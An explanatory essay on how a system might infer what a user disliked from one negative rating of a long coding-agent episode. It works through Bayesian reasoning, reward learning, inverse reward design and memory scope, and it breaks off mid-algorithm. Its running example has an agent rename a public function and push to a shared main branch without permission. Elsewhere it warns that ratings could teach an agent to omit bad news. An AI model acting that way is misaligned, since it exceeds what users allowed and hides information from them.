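# Inferring what a user objected to from one negative rating of a long agent episode

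## The problem: one rating, many possible reasons

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. It can run commands, edit files, search the web or send messages, and it continues until it judges the task finished. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that agents, unlike earlier generative AI, "can act, with direct effects on their environment". Many products ask the user to rate this work with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Inferring the objection behind a thumbs-down means working out what the user disliked, so that the agent can avoid it later without giving up things the user liked or didn't mind. This is fairly easy after a one-line answer, but hard when the agent has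 taken dozens of actions and the user has rated all of them with one click.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test for a date-parsing function. At step 12 the test passes. At step 18 the agent renames a public function that nobody had mentioned and that other programs may call by name. At step 25 it installs a new package of outside code, and at step 39 it pushes everything, without asking, to the main branch, which the whole team shares. It finishes at step 40 with a 900-word summary. The job has taken 50 minutes, and the user clicks thumbs-down without writing a comment.

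### Six candidate objections

The objection is the feature or features of the work that actually caused the rating. This one could be any of the following:

- **The push.** Code that the user had not seen reached colleagues, or perhaps customers.
- **The package.** Somebody now has to vet and update outside code that the task may not have needed.
- **The rename.** Programs that call the function by its old name will break.
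- **The summary.** The user wanted a line or two.
- **The slowness.** Fifty minutes is a long time to wait for one test.
- **None of these.** The user meant to click thumbs-up, or the summary contained correct but unwelcome news, say that the old parser had been storing wrong dates for months.

The user may have objected to several things at once. The first five candidates alone allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, including none of the five, and the click is compatible with all of them. Most developers would guess that the user objected to the push. That guess is probably sensible, but it relies on what developers in general dislike. A user who has allowed pushes all year and can't stand long summaries could have made the same click.

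The last candidate is easy to forget, because a system that looks for a fault in 40 steps will nearly always find one. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists accidental clicks, surface impressions and the late discovery of bugs among the reasons why ratings of coding agents are noisy. Negative ratings given for unwelcome news are a worse problem, because they could teach an agent to leave bad news out of its summaries. That would make the agent worse, but its ratings might well go up.

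### Which step, which feature, how far

An episode is the whole record of a task, from the request to the final message. Technical papers often call it a trajectory. It consists of steps, each of which is one action by the agent and its result, such as a command and its output, an edit, or a message. When a user gives an episode a negative rating, the system has to work out which step or steps the user objected to.

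This problem is closely related to credit assignment, which means working out how much each step contributed to a result when the only score is for the whole episode. In reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores high and weakens behaviour that scores low, the simplest procedure applies that single score, called the outcome reward, to every step equally. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes how one wrong tool call at the third turn of a long episode receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. In the date-parsing episode, the edit that repaired the test would receive the same penalty as the push.

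The analogy with credit assignment is limited, because that work usually starts from a score for success or failure at the task, and here the task succeeded. An automatic check would give the episode full marks, and a search for a mistake that made the task fail would find nothing. According to Wang and colleagues, success in real use also depends on whether people can review and maintain the change and whether it saves the user work. Some reasons for a negative rating can't be traced to a single step. The 50 minutes built up over all 40 steps, and a mis-clicked rating has nothing to do with any of them.

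Even if the system settles on step 39, it still has to decide which feature of that step mattered. A feature is a describable property of an episode that a user may care about, and the push had several. It went to the main branch when a side branch was available, happened without permission, included the rename and the package along with the fix, and perhaps landed an hour before a release. A user who minded the missing permission wants the agent to ask next time, whereas one who minded the destination wants it to use a side branch without asking. Wang and colleagues use a list of 24 features of coding sessions, and two closely fit this episode: scope creep, which would cover the rename, and risky actions without permission. Assigning a rating to particular steps or features is called attribution.

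Then comes the question of reach. Ai (2026), in *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval*, asks it about a traveller who rejects an itinerary: does the lesson hold for this session, for this user, for a group of similar users or for everyone? A wrong answer can carry one person's preference into other people's agents. The set of situations in which a lesson is warranted is its scope. Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, give this a compact form. Write sc(H) for the situations in which the lesson from an interaction H is warranted, and sc(m) for the situations that a stored lesson m claims to cover. The stored lesson over-generalizes when

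sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅,

that is, when it covers at least one situation that the interaction gave no warrant for. Swap the two sets and the formula describes under-generalization, a lesson that leaves out situations it ought to cover. Their example runs in the permissive direction: during a routine clean-up a user tells the agent "go ahead, no need to check with me", and the agent records that it should not ask for confirmation before taking actions. A thumbs-down after an unrequested push invites the opposite mistake.

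If the user was objecting to the push, the rule "always ask before acting" would have prevented it. But the agent would also have to ask before opening each file. In an episode like this one, that means some 40 requests for approval, and a user who has clicked "yes" to 38 harmless ones may not read the one that matters. The rule "do not push to main in this repository on release day" avoids those requests, but the agent would push again the next day or in another repository, and the user would have to object again to something they thought they had dealt with. A better rule would be "ask before pushing to a branch that other people use, unless the user has already told you to push". This adds one question at the end of some tasks, and a finished fix may have to wait until the user is available to answer.

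If the user objected to the summary, none of the three rules would help. The agent would ask before pushing and then write another 900 words. Even a carefully scoped rule can do harm if it addresses the wrong problem. According to *Decision Context* (2026), a paper on how agents learn from corrections, a rule used where it does not apply can leave an agent worse off than having no memory at all. Learning nothing is also a risk. *MindMemOS* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, warns against both discarding useful corrections and turning passing feedback into unconditional long-term memory.

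### Ratings, comparisons and corrections

Researchers often model what a user wants as a reward function, a rule that gives every episode a number, higher for episodes the user would like better. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, illustrate the idea with a robot that has to get past a rug. Their reward function has three weights, one for avoiding the rug, one for not getting it dirty and one for reaching the goal. The coding episode fits the same mould:

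r(episode) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

where each f is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and each w expresses how much the user likes or dislikes that feature. Imagine two users who both put +5 on the repaired test. One puts −8 on the push and does not care about the rest, for a total of −3. The other has no objection to the push but puts −2 on each of the rename, the package, the summary and the slowness, which also comes to −3. If both click thumbs-down whenever the total falls below zero, their ratings are identical, and the lessons they would want the agent to draw have nothing in common. Real users surely don't add things up this neatly, which makes the inference harder still.

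*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines a rating as a judgement that assigns a value to a target, such as good or bad, or a number from 1 to 10. A comparison judges two targets relative to each other. A correction starts from imperfect behaviour and supplies something better. These three types of feedback provide quite different information.

Even the meaning of a thumbs-down depends on something outside the record. Jeon and colleagues treat a punishment as a sign that the person would have preferred the behaviour they expected, because, they note, people reward and punish a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. On that reading, a user who gives a thumbs-down is comparing the episode with an unrecorded alternative, perhaps one that stopped at step 12.

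In a real comparison, both sides can be inspected. If a user sees two versions of the date-parsing episode that differ only in the push and prefers the one without it, that preference is evidence about the push but not about the rename, which both versions contain. Similarly, in the rug example, when both of the robot's paths reach the goal, a choice between them shows an attitude to the rug but not to the goal. If the two episodes differ in five ways, most of the ambiguity about the reason for the preference returns.

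A correction usually gives more information than a rating. "Undo the push and open a pull request" (submit the change for review first) identifies the step the user disliked and what they wanted instead. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, sorts such pushback into four kinds. The user may correct the agent (it got something wrong or did it differently from the request), reject what it did or proposed, interrupt it before it finishes, or redirect it to another approach. Each of these ties the complaint to a moment. A user who interrupts right after step 18 has most likely seen the rename, whereas a thumbs-down typically comes at the end of the interaction, long after whatever annoyed the user. Even with a correction, it can be unclear how widely the complaint applies. *Decision Context* points out that a failure on one subject may or may not carry over to others, and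 a user who wants this push undone has not said whether the same applies to the next repository.

Some ratings arrive without a transcript of the episode. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, sometimes asks users "How is Claude doing this session?" According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company records only the rating from this question and receives the transcript only if the user agrees to a separate request. Without a transcript, it can't look through the agent's steps for the one the user objected to. Users also seldom leave ratings of any kind.

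### Where the system keeps the lesson

A lesson must be stored somewhere to outlast the session. One place is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user clicks either thumb in the company's consumer products, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train models on it after removing the link to the user's ID. A lesson learned this way can reach everyone who uses a later model. But without that link, training can hardly teach the model that one particular developer dislikes long summaries.

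Lessons stored in weights are also hard to inspect, hard to delete and expensive to update, according to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026). Du gives this as the reason most deployed agents keep their memory outside the model. Ai adds that retraining for every user, task and correction is rarely feasible, so what a system learns after release often depends on what it writes down. *Route to Remember* (2026) proposes combining both approaches by training a user's own memory into weights and using a text store to check the answers.

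The other place is a memory note, text that an agent writes about a user or a task and reads again in later sessions. In Claude Code these notes are plain text files. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent writes them from the user's corrections and preferences, an index of them loads at the start of every conversation, and the user can edit or delete them at any time. Where a lesson is stored partly determines how widely it applies. The agent's own notes stay with one project, while separate instruction files can apply to specific file paths, a project, all of one user's projects or a whole organisation. A note about the push would therefore stay in the date-parsing repository by default, although the user's dislike of surprise pushes very likely extends beyond it.

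A thumbs-down gives no reason, so any reason the agent records in a note is its own guess. In later sessions, the agent may treat that guess as a fact about the user. The guess can also keep the agent from seeing evidence against it, a risk Du calls self-reinforcing error. For example, an agent that wrongly notes "this user never wants new packages" stops installing them, so it never sees the user accept one. Careful wording doesn't prevent every error, because the agent can still apply a sound note too broadly. Liang and colleagues distinguish this problem from a note that is too broad when the agent writes it.

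### What the different kinds of evidence can answer

Formal models start from assumptions about how a rating depends on what the user wants. Under those assumptions, researchers can work out which objections remain possible after one thumbs-down and how many more rated episodes they would need to identify the right one. But the models can't establish whether users behave as assumed, so researchers also need to give people an agent to use, collect their ratings and corrections, and find out what they meant.

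In experiments with learning systems, the experimenter can plant the true cause and check whether the learner finds it. The typical mistake is causal confusion, which means relying on a feature that merely accompanies the true cause of a person's action or judgment. If every unrequested push came with a long summary, a learner might shorten its summaries and keep pushing. Benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) measure whether a model can find the decisive error step, which annotators label as the earliest step whose mistake caused the task to fail. These results bear directly on which step the user objected to, but only for failed tasks. Training studies test whether an agent improves when the penalty applies only to selected steps, and experiments with memory notes test how broadly an agent applies a lesson after writing it down. Records of deployed products show what feedback users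 send and what happens to it, but seldom what the user had in mind.

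## Formal models: a rating as evidence about what the user wants

Bayes' rule is the standard way to weigh rival explanations of one observation. It multiplies how plausible each explanation was beforehand by how well that explanation predicts the observation. For a thumbs-down it reads

P(objection | thumbs-down) ∝ P(objection) × P(thumbs-down | objection).

P(objection) is the prior, the probability of an objection before the click. The last term is the likelihood, the chance that a user with that objection would click thumbs-down on this episode. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the objection after the click. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum of all the products makes the posteriors add up to 1.

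### The date-parsing episode in numbers

Assume for simplicity that the user minds at most one of the five things on the list. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Candidate | Prior | Chance of a thumbs-down | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.090 | 0.38 |
| Package | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.040 | 0.17 |
| Rename | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.060 | 0.25 |
| Summary | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.08 |
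| Slowness | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.08 |
| None of these | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.009 | 0.04 |

The priors are based on a guess that long summaries bother more users than unrequested pushes do, and the likelihoods on a guess that few people give a bad rating over a summary alone. With these numbers, the push is the most likely reason for the bad rating, but an agent that blamed it would be wrong more often than right.

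A single click can't narrow down the objection much further. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. A rating with two possible values carries at most one bit about the objection on average, and carries that much only if both values are equally likely and the click depends only on the objection. Here the chance of a thumbs-down is 0.239 (the sum of the products), so the click carries 0.79 bits. But 0.61 of those bits are noise, because a user with any given objection might click either way. That leaves 0.18 bits about the objection, out of an initial uncertainty of 2.47 bits among the six candidates.

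The click lowers the probability of "none of these" from 0.30 to 0.04, but it does not help distinguish the package from the rename. Both have a likelihood of 0.4, so the odds between them stay at 2 to 3 and the prior alone determines which ranks higher. For the user who is happy with pushes but not with long summaries, 0.13 of the prior should move from the push to the summary. The same click then leaves the push at 0.07 and the rename in the lead at 0.34. The summary reaches only 0.19 because the table still gives a low probability that someone would click thumbs-down over a summary. That probability is probably also wrong for this user, so the system would have to know both what the user dislikes and what drives them to complain.

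### Adding a second episode

The same user later gives a thumbs-up to an episode with a rename, a new package, a long summary and slow work, but no push. If the user minds the push, this episode contains nothing they object to, so the chance of a thumbs-up is 0.97. The chance is also 0.97 if they mind none of the five features, 0.9 if the summary, 0.8 if the slowness, and 0.6 if either the package or the rename. Multiplying the earlier posteriors by these chances and rescaling gives 0.46 for the push, 0.19 for the rename, 0.13 for the package, 0.09 for the summary, 0.08 for the slowness and 0.05 for none of them. If the user then gave a thumbs-down to a third episode with the push and none of the other four features, the probability that they mind the push would rise to 0.94.

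A repeat of the original episode with a second thumbs-down would also have raised the probability that the user objected to the push, from 0.38 to 0.54. But the push's lead over the package and the rename would have grown only because of the guess that pushes provoke bad ratings more reliably (0.6 against 0.4). If all three likelihoods were 0.5, even a thousand identical episodes would not change the odds among them. Contrast between episodes separates the reasons because it relies on which features were present and much less on guesses about how easily each one provokes a complaint.

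### Why people click

Behind every likelihood is some theory of the rater. Jeon and colleagues, who treat a punishment as a preference for the behaviour the person expected, turn that idea into a formula. In terms of a thumbs-down it is

P(thumbs-down | r) = exp(β·r(expected)) / [exp(β·r(expected)) + exp(β·r(actual))].

Here r is the user's reward function and β is a rationality parameter. At β = 0 the click is a coin toss. When β is large, the user almost always clicks thumbs-down if the actual episode is worse than the expected one. If r is a weighted sum of features, any feature with the same value in the actual and expected episodes cancels out.

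Suppose the two users with identical ratings, one with −8 on the push and the other with −2 on each of the other four features, both expected the agent to stop at step 12. The episode then falls 8 short for each of them. With β = 0.25, each clicks thumbs-down with probability 0.88, and their probabilities would be equal at any other β too. If both users instead expected slow work and a long summary, because this agent always works that way, the second user's shortfall drops to 4 and the probability to 0.73, while the first user stays at 0.88. The result therefore depends on the alternative each user expected, which is not recorded. Jeon and colleagues warn that wrong guesses about such alternatives can lead to a worse estimate of the reward.

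*MAVRL* (2026), a method for learning reward functions from several types of feedback, instead models ratings with fixed thresholds. Each episode has a hidden quality, and the person's rating depends on where that quality, plus some noise, falls relative to the thresholds. A scale with only two ratings has one threshold. In this model, a long summary lowers the episode's quality even if the user expected it.

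The table assumes a user who always clicks one thumb or the other, but users also decide whether to rate at all. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality* (2026) represents this with a separate parameter, κ, which is how many times as likely a user is to rate a bad answer as a good one. If a share q of answers is good, the ratio of thumbs-downs to thumbs-ups is κ(1 − q)/q. With 80% good answers and κ = 3, a product would collect three thumbs-downs for every four thumbs-ups. The decision to rate also affects how to interpret a single click. If people who mind a push complain at once and people who mind a long summary just close the window, a thumbs-down is stronger evidence that the user minded the push.

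Researchers could measure these quantities instead of guessing them. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) uses a data set in which people who rated an AI-written search overview 3 or less out of 5 also ticked their reasons. One person searched for conference poster layouts, viewed the overview for 42.6 seconds and then searched again with different words. One version of the inference system attributed the second search to "Not What I Wanted", but the person had left that box empty and ticked "Too Verbose". A few thousand such ticks for coding episodes would give much better numbers than the table's. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) learns from complete profiles of earlier users which preferences tend to go together, and uses those patterns as the prior for each new user.

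### Inverse reward design

The fullest formal treatment of what feedback doesn't settle about a person's wishes concerns reward functions that people write down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She thinks about grass and dirt but not about lava, so her reward function contains no sensible penalty for lava, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive into it.

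Their remedy is to treat the written reward function as an observation about what Alice wants, made with a particular training environment in view. Let w* be the weights she truly holds, w̃ the weights she wrote down and M̃ the training environment. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals (so many steps on grass, so many on dirt) of the paths the robot would take in M̃ if it followed w̃. The likelihood is then

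P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · w*ᵀφ̃).

The product w*ᵀφ̃ is the true value, to Alice, of the behaviour that her written function produces. She is therefore more likely to write functions that lead to good behaviour in the environment she is looking at, and β expresses how good she is at this. Bayes' rule turns the model round:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · wᵀφ̃) / Z̃(w).

The normalizing constant Z̃(w) sums exp(β · wᵀφ̃) over every reward function that Alice could have written, each with its own φ̃. Without it, weights that put a high value on all behaviour would come out as probable whatever Alice wrote. It is very hard to compute because each term requires solving a planning problem, there may be infinitely many terms, and the sum must be recomputed for each candidate w.

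Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two ways of approximating the constant. One draws a finite sample of reward functions, plans a path for each and adds up the results. The other uses the constant from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. This constant is a sum over possible paths instead of reward functions. In effect, the robot acts as if Alice had shown it β demonstrations with the feature totals φ̃, so a more trusted designer counts as having given more demonstrations.

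The robot then draws several possible sets of reward weights from its posterior and picks the path that does best under the worst of them. Maximizing expected reward would ignore the uncertainty, because it is the same as planning with the average weights. Choosing the worst weights separately at each time step worked better than choosing them once for the whole path, probably because each sample then only has to capture the danger of one kind of terrain. Rewards are meaningful only relative to a reference point, so finding the worst case also requires one, and the average features from the training environment worked best.

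The tests used grid maps called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The tests measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. In the simplest version, the robot could recognize lava but had no reliable weight for it. The literal robot went through the lava, and the robot with inverse reward design went around it. In another version, the robot had two sensors that agreed during training, but in the test some cells looked like grass to one and like the target to the other. The literal robot could mistake these cells for the target, while the robot with inverse reward design went to the target on which both sensors agreed.

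In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements for each cell. Alice's reward function, fitted to 1,000 examples of known terrain, gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Inverse reward design still avoided lava about as well as in the simple versions. All methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, because it could label a lava cell as a target before any reward was calculated. Systems that reduce an agent's episode to a fixed set of labels before looking for the objection probably run a similar risk.

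### Features that did not vary

The robot is uncertain about its weight for lava because no path on the training map crosses lava. The lava total is therefore zero for every reward function Alice could have written, so the lava weight drops out of both exp(β · wᵀφ̃) and Z̃(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for lava is the same as the prior. This can also happen with a feature that is present on the map. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding the same amount of a feature to every path leaves the posterior unchanged, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

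Their paper deals with stated rewards, not ratings, so applying the result to ratings is an inference. It is a small one, because Jeon and colleagues derive both stated rewards and punishments from one general formula. Feedback carries no information about features that did not vary in the setting where the person gave it. If every episode a user has rated ended with a 900-word summary, their ratings can't distinguish a dislike of long summaries from a general tendency to give low ratings. If every push came with a rename, the ratings may show how much the user dislikes the two together, but not how much they dislike each one. With only one rated episode, we can compare it only with whatever the user expected.

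The same difficulty applies to scope. The date-parsing thumbs-down comes from one repository on one day, so it gives no evidence about other repositories or days. The notes "never push to main, anywhere" and "do not push to main in this repository" predict the click equally well. Only the prior, or later episodes in different repositories, can favor one note over the other.

Worst-case planning is better suited to avoiding lava than to doing office work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if the training map had contained none. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will solve this problem. A coding agent that was equally wary of everything outside its rated experience would come close to following the "always ask before acting" rule, with its 40 requests for approval.

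### Several environments and chosen questions

Combining feedback from different settings is one way to obtain variation. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward function for each training environment and multiplied the evidence:

P(w* | all written functions) ∝ P(w*) × P(w̃₁ | w*, M̃₁) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w*, M̃ₙ).

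In one study, 30 people tuned sliders for grid maps. In another, 60 people did so for a robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person's head and torso and from a vase. Compared with writing a single function for all environments at once, the method took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret (the true reward lost by not behaving optimally) in new environments. The advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. When every map contained all five, people had to consider them all at once and did about as well with either method. Participants could see the path they were supposed to produce, though, so the studies don't show how well people express their own wishes.

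The two-episode calculation for the push is the same kind of product and also assumes that each piece of feedback depends only on the person's true wishes and the setting. Ratings may well violate this assumption, since a user still annoyed about Monday's push might give Tuesday's harmless episode a thumbs-down.

The system can also choose what to ask. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a flight-shopping agent. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. In testing, the agent correctly picks a $7 non-stop daytime flight, so she never notices that her reward function lacks a penalty for overnight flights. The paper's method has her choose between two reward functions, one of which would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but her answer reveals that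 she wants to avoid overnight flights, which the agent's correct choice in testing did not.

The method selects the question with the largest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | true reward).

H is the uncertainty in bits. The first term is larger for questions whose answers are harder to predict, and the second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew exactly what the user wanted. The same formula can compare next episodes after the date-parsing thumbs-down. With the illustrative numbers, the user's reaction to an identical episode is nearly a coin toss, at 0.98 bits, but 0.88 of that is noise, so the gain is only 0.10. Leaving out the push and keeping everything else gains 0.15 bits, and pushing while doing nothing else objectionable gains 0.32. That last experiment would mean publishing unseen code again to find out whether the user minds,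 so asking the user about the two options would be much better.

In simulations with up to a million candidate reward functions, asking as few as five questions with small sets of options led to better behaviour in new environments than full inverse reward design. Large sets did better on the first question. The simulated users answered according to the likelihood and β that the method assumed, so the simulations didn't test what happens when the model of the user is wrong. No choice of question helped with features absent from the training environment.

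### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations need a list of features. If the push is left off the list in the worked example, the rename rises to 0.40, slightly more than the push ever had after one click, and nothing in the result shows that a feature is missing. *Bayesian Test-Time Inference of Task-Aligned Similarity from Weak Interactive Feedback* (Liang and Kawaguchi, 2026) reports a comparable test of BASIS, a system that uses scores and preferences to infer which criterion, such as structure or style, matters for the current choice. With the full list of criteria, BASIS's choices between draft responses had a win rate of 63.8%, against 61.4% for a fixed blend of the same criteria. On reasoning problems the figures were 73.1% and 72.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

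When Liang and Kawaguchi removed the most useful criterion, BASIS fell to 61.0% and 70.7%, below the fixed blend on both tasks, and it failed despite high confidence in 9.2% of cases. Switching to the fixed blend whenever the feedback fitted badly cut these confident failures to 4.8%. Expanding the list to 24 criteria, many of them irrelevant, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Extra criteria therefore seem to do little harm compared with a missing one. Only experiments with people can show how often real objections involve a criterion missing from the list.

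Some errors in the model of the rater do little harm. BASIS's success rate at finding a hidden concept fell from 68.1% to 66.6% at worst when the noise in the feedback had a different shape from the one it assumed. Systematic error is more serious because, unlike random noise, it doesn't tend to average out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list it among the things their model of the designer leaves out. Suppose users who mind none of the five features click thumbs-down 15% of the time, rather than the 3% in the table, because they dislike bad news. The probability of "none of these" then rises from 0.04 to 0.16, and that of the push falls to 0.33. Worse, if bad news usually comes in long summaries, further ratings will make the agent increasingly certain that the summaries are the problem.

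A linear reward function gives each feature a separate weight, so it can't represent a dislike of a combination. For example, a user may accept pushes and accept new packages but object to a push that includes a package nobody has vetted. Mindermann and colleagues simulated users whose true reward contained hundreds of interactions between features. A learner that assumed a linear reward became nearly certain of its answer and still behaved badly in new environments. Allowing for interactions solved this problem in the simulation, where the features were known. For ratings, it adds ten pairs to a list of five features, and each pair needs episodes that distinguish it from the others.

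### Language models and the same inference

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 applies this inference to language models, and the arithmetic is the easy part. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether models could identify invented proteins from a series of experiments, with the prior and likelihoods stated in the prompt. Models that had to answer without reasoning first broke Bayes' rule, and their success was at least 30% below that of an ideal Bayesian. With reasoning, they came close to the exact posterior. On problems without an exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, matched the ideal when it could run code.

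Consistency over time was weaker. When Filbry and colleagues asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, the answers contradicted one another in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every model and rule. Gemini's rate fell to 10% within a single conversation. They recommend keeping an explicit record of beliefs between conversations. For an agent with memory notes, that would mean writing "push 0.38, rename 0.25" instead of "the user dislikes pushes", so that it can revise the probabilities when it gets more evidence.

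No prompt can state the true likelihoods of a thumbs-down, so some methods estimate them with the language model. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) asks a model how likely a person would be to take each action under each hypothesis about their preferences, then applies Bayes' rule outside the model. *Where and What* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for a shopping assistant. When a customer agrees that the blue jeans are the right size but asks for other options, the system compares how probable that remark would be if the customer liked each item in view and if they disliked it. This identifies the grey trousers the customer wanted, but not what was wrong with the jeans. On one benchmark, the system ranked the right item first in 38.75% of cases, compared with 31.88% without the Bayesian component. *SIRCA* (2026)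 traces negative feedback to a step in an agent's episode, but it uses a graph of how errors spread and doesn't compute a posterior.

Models can also be trained to make this inference. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that recommend one of three flights in each of five rounds and see the user's actual choice after each round. The user's hidden preferences concern departure time, duration, stops and price. A model trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, some of them wrong, later agreed with that assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a model trained on the users' true choices. Apparently, models learn more about handling uncertainty from good guesses than from correct answers that couldn't yet be known. The task is easier than interpreting a thumbs-down,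 because the list of features is complete and the user's choice also identifies the option they preferred.

A few words from the user can provide information that would otherwise take several contrasting episodes to gather. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) updated a posterior over flight preferences from a customer's remarks. In *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a driver corrects a semi-autonomous car by steering and may also speak. From the steering alone, the car changes the weight of every feature the correction affected, so a swerve away from traffic cones can also give it a false belief about puddles. A coding agent would have the same problem if a user reverted everything after step 12. QuickLAP passes the driver's words to a language model, which marks the relevant features and estimates how far each weight should move and with what confidence, while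 the prior keeps the other weights nearly unchanged. "Stay away from the cones" produces a large, confident change, but "Stay away!" near a cone and a puddle could refer to either, so it produces a cautious one. QuickLAP reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with using the corrections alone or combining them with speech in simpler ways.

In *From Weights to Words* (2026), each time the user chooses between two options, the system writes out in plain sentences what it would infer from the choice, and the user confirms, removes or edits each sentence. The user's responses then serve as a prior for the preference model.

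## Formal results: how many rated episodes it takes to find the cause

Reinforcement learning theorists have worked out how many rated episodes a learner needs, under assumptions that vary by paper. Most of their models use the same kind of sum as before, adding up a hidden score for each step or feature. The user reveals only the total or, with a thumbs up or down, roughly whether it is above zero.

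If the date-parsing episode has a total of −3, the 40 steps give one equation:

r₁ + r₂ + … + r₄₀ = −3.

It has infinitely many solutions. The push could account for the whole −3, or all 40 steps could be slightly annoying. Describing the episode by a few features leaves fewer unknowns, but even then a good supply of episodes may not be enough. Suppose a user gives four episodes numerical scores, which are more informative than thumbs:

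| Episode | Push | Rename | Long summary | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | −5 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | −4 |
| 3 | no | no | yes | −1 |
| 4 | no | no | no | 0 |

The four episodes give four equations in three unknowns, but they don't determine how much of the low score comes from the push and how much from the rename. The equation for episode 1 is the sum of those for episodes 2 and 3, and episode 4 only confirms that work with none of these features scores zero. The long summary is therefore worth −1, and the push and the rename are worth −4 together. The table exactly fits a user who puts −4 on the push and doesn't mind the rename, a user with the opposite tastes, or one who likes renames (+2) and detests pushes (−6). Any number of further episodes of these four kinds would leave these possibilities open, because the push and the rename always occur together. One episode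 with a push and no rename would distinguish them, provided the scores contain no noise.

### Scores for whole episodes

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, studied a learner that receives only a total score at the end of each episode. There are S possible states of the environment and A possible actions, and each of the S × A pairs has a hidden average reward between 0 and 1. An episode has H steps. The learner sees which pairs occurred and the noisy sum of their rewards, and it estimates the rewards by least squares:

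r̂ = the r that minimizes Σₖ (dₖ · r − Vₖ)² + λ‖r‖².

Here dₖ counts how often each pair occurred in episode k, Vₖ is the total score for that episode, and λ is a penalty that keeps the estimates small where there is little data. With a small λ, the formula assigns −2 each to the push and the rename in the table, because equal shares have the smallest sum of squares. Nothing in the scores supports that split, and an agent that acted on it could blame a harmless rename for half of the negative score.

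The remedy is to choose informative episodes. Before each episode, the algorithm estimates the rewards and gives every policy (a rule for choosing actions) a bonus. The bonus is larger when earlier episodes provide little information about the combination of pairs the policy would produce. The algorithm then runs the policy with the highest estimated score plus bonus and adds the new total to the data. In the table's example, pushing without renaming would get a large bonus.

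Theorists measure such algorithms by their total regret over K episodes. For this algorithm, when it knows how actions change the environment, the regret satisfies

R(K) ≤ C · S · A · H · √K · log(KH/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a fixed constant. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√K, and halving it takes about four times as many episodes. No episode can lose more than H, so the bound is empty until K exceeds about (SA)², even ignoring the constant and the logarithm. With 100 pairs, that means 10,000 rated episodes. Choosing the policy is also computationally hard in general. Efroni and colleagues offer a faster version that adds random noise to the estimates in place of the bonus, at the price of replacing SA in the bound with (SA)^(3/2).

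An agent can have low regret without finding the cause, though. If the user in the table gets no benefit from pushes or renames, an agent that avoids both loses nothing and never learns which one the user objected to. If the user wants the renames, avoiding both is an over-generalization.

### One thumb per episode

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, analysed the case closest to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The learner gets one binary label y per episode, with

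P(y = 1) = μ(w* · φ(episode)), where μ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The feature map φ turns the whole episode into d numbers, and the hidden vector w* holds the rater's weights. Since φ describes the episode as a whole, it can include the 50 minutes of waiting. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Fit the weights to all past episodes and labels by logistic regression.
2. Predict the chance of a positive label for each possible episode, and add bonuses where the features or the effects of actions are still uncertain.
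3. Choose the policy with the highest average of these optimistic predictions.
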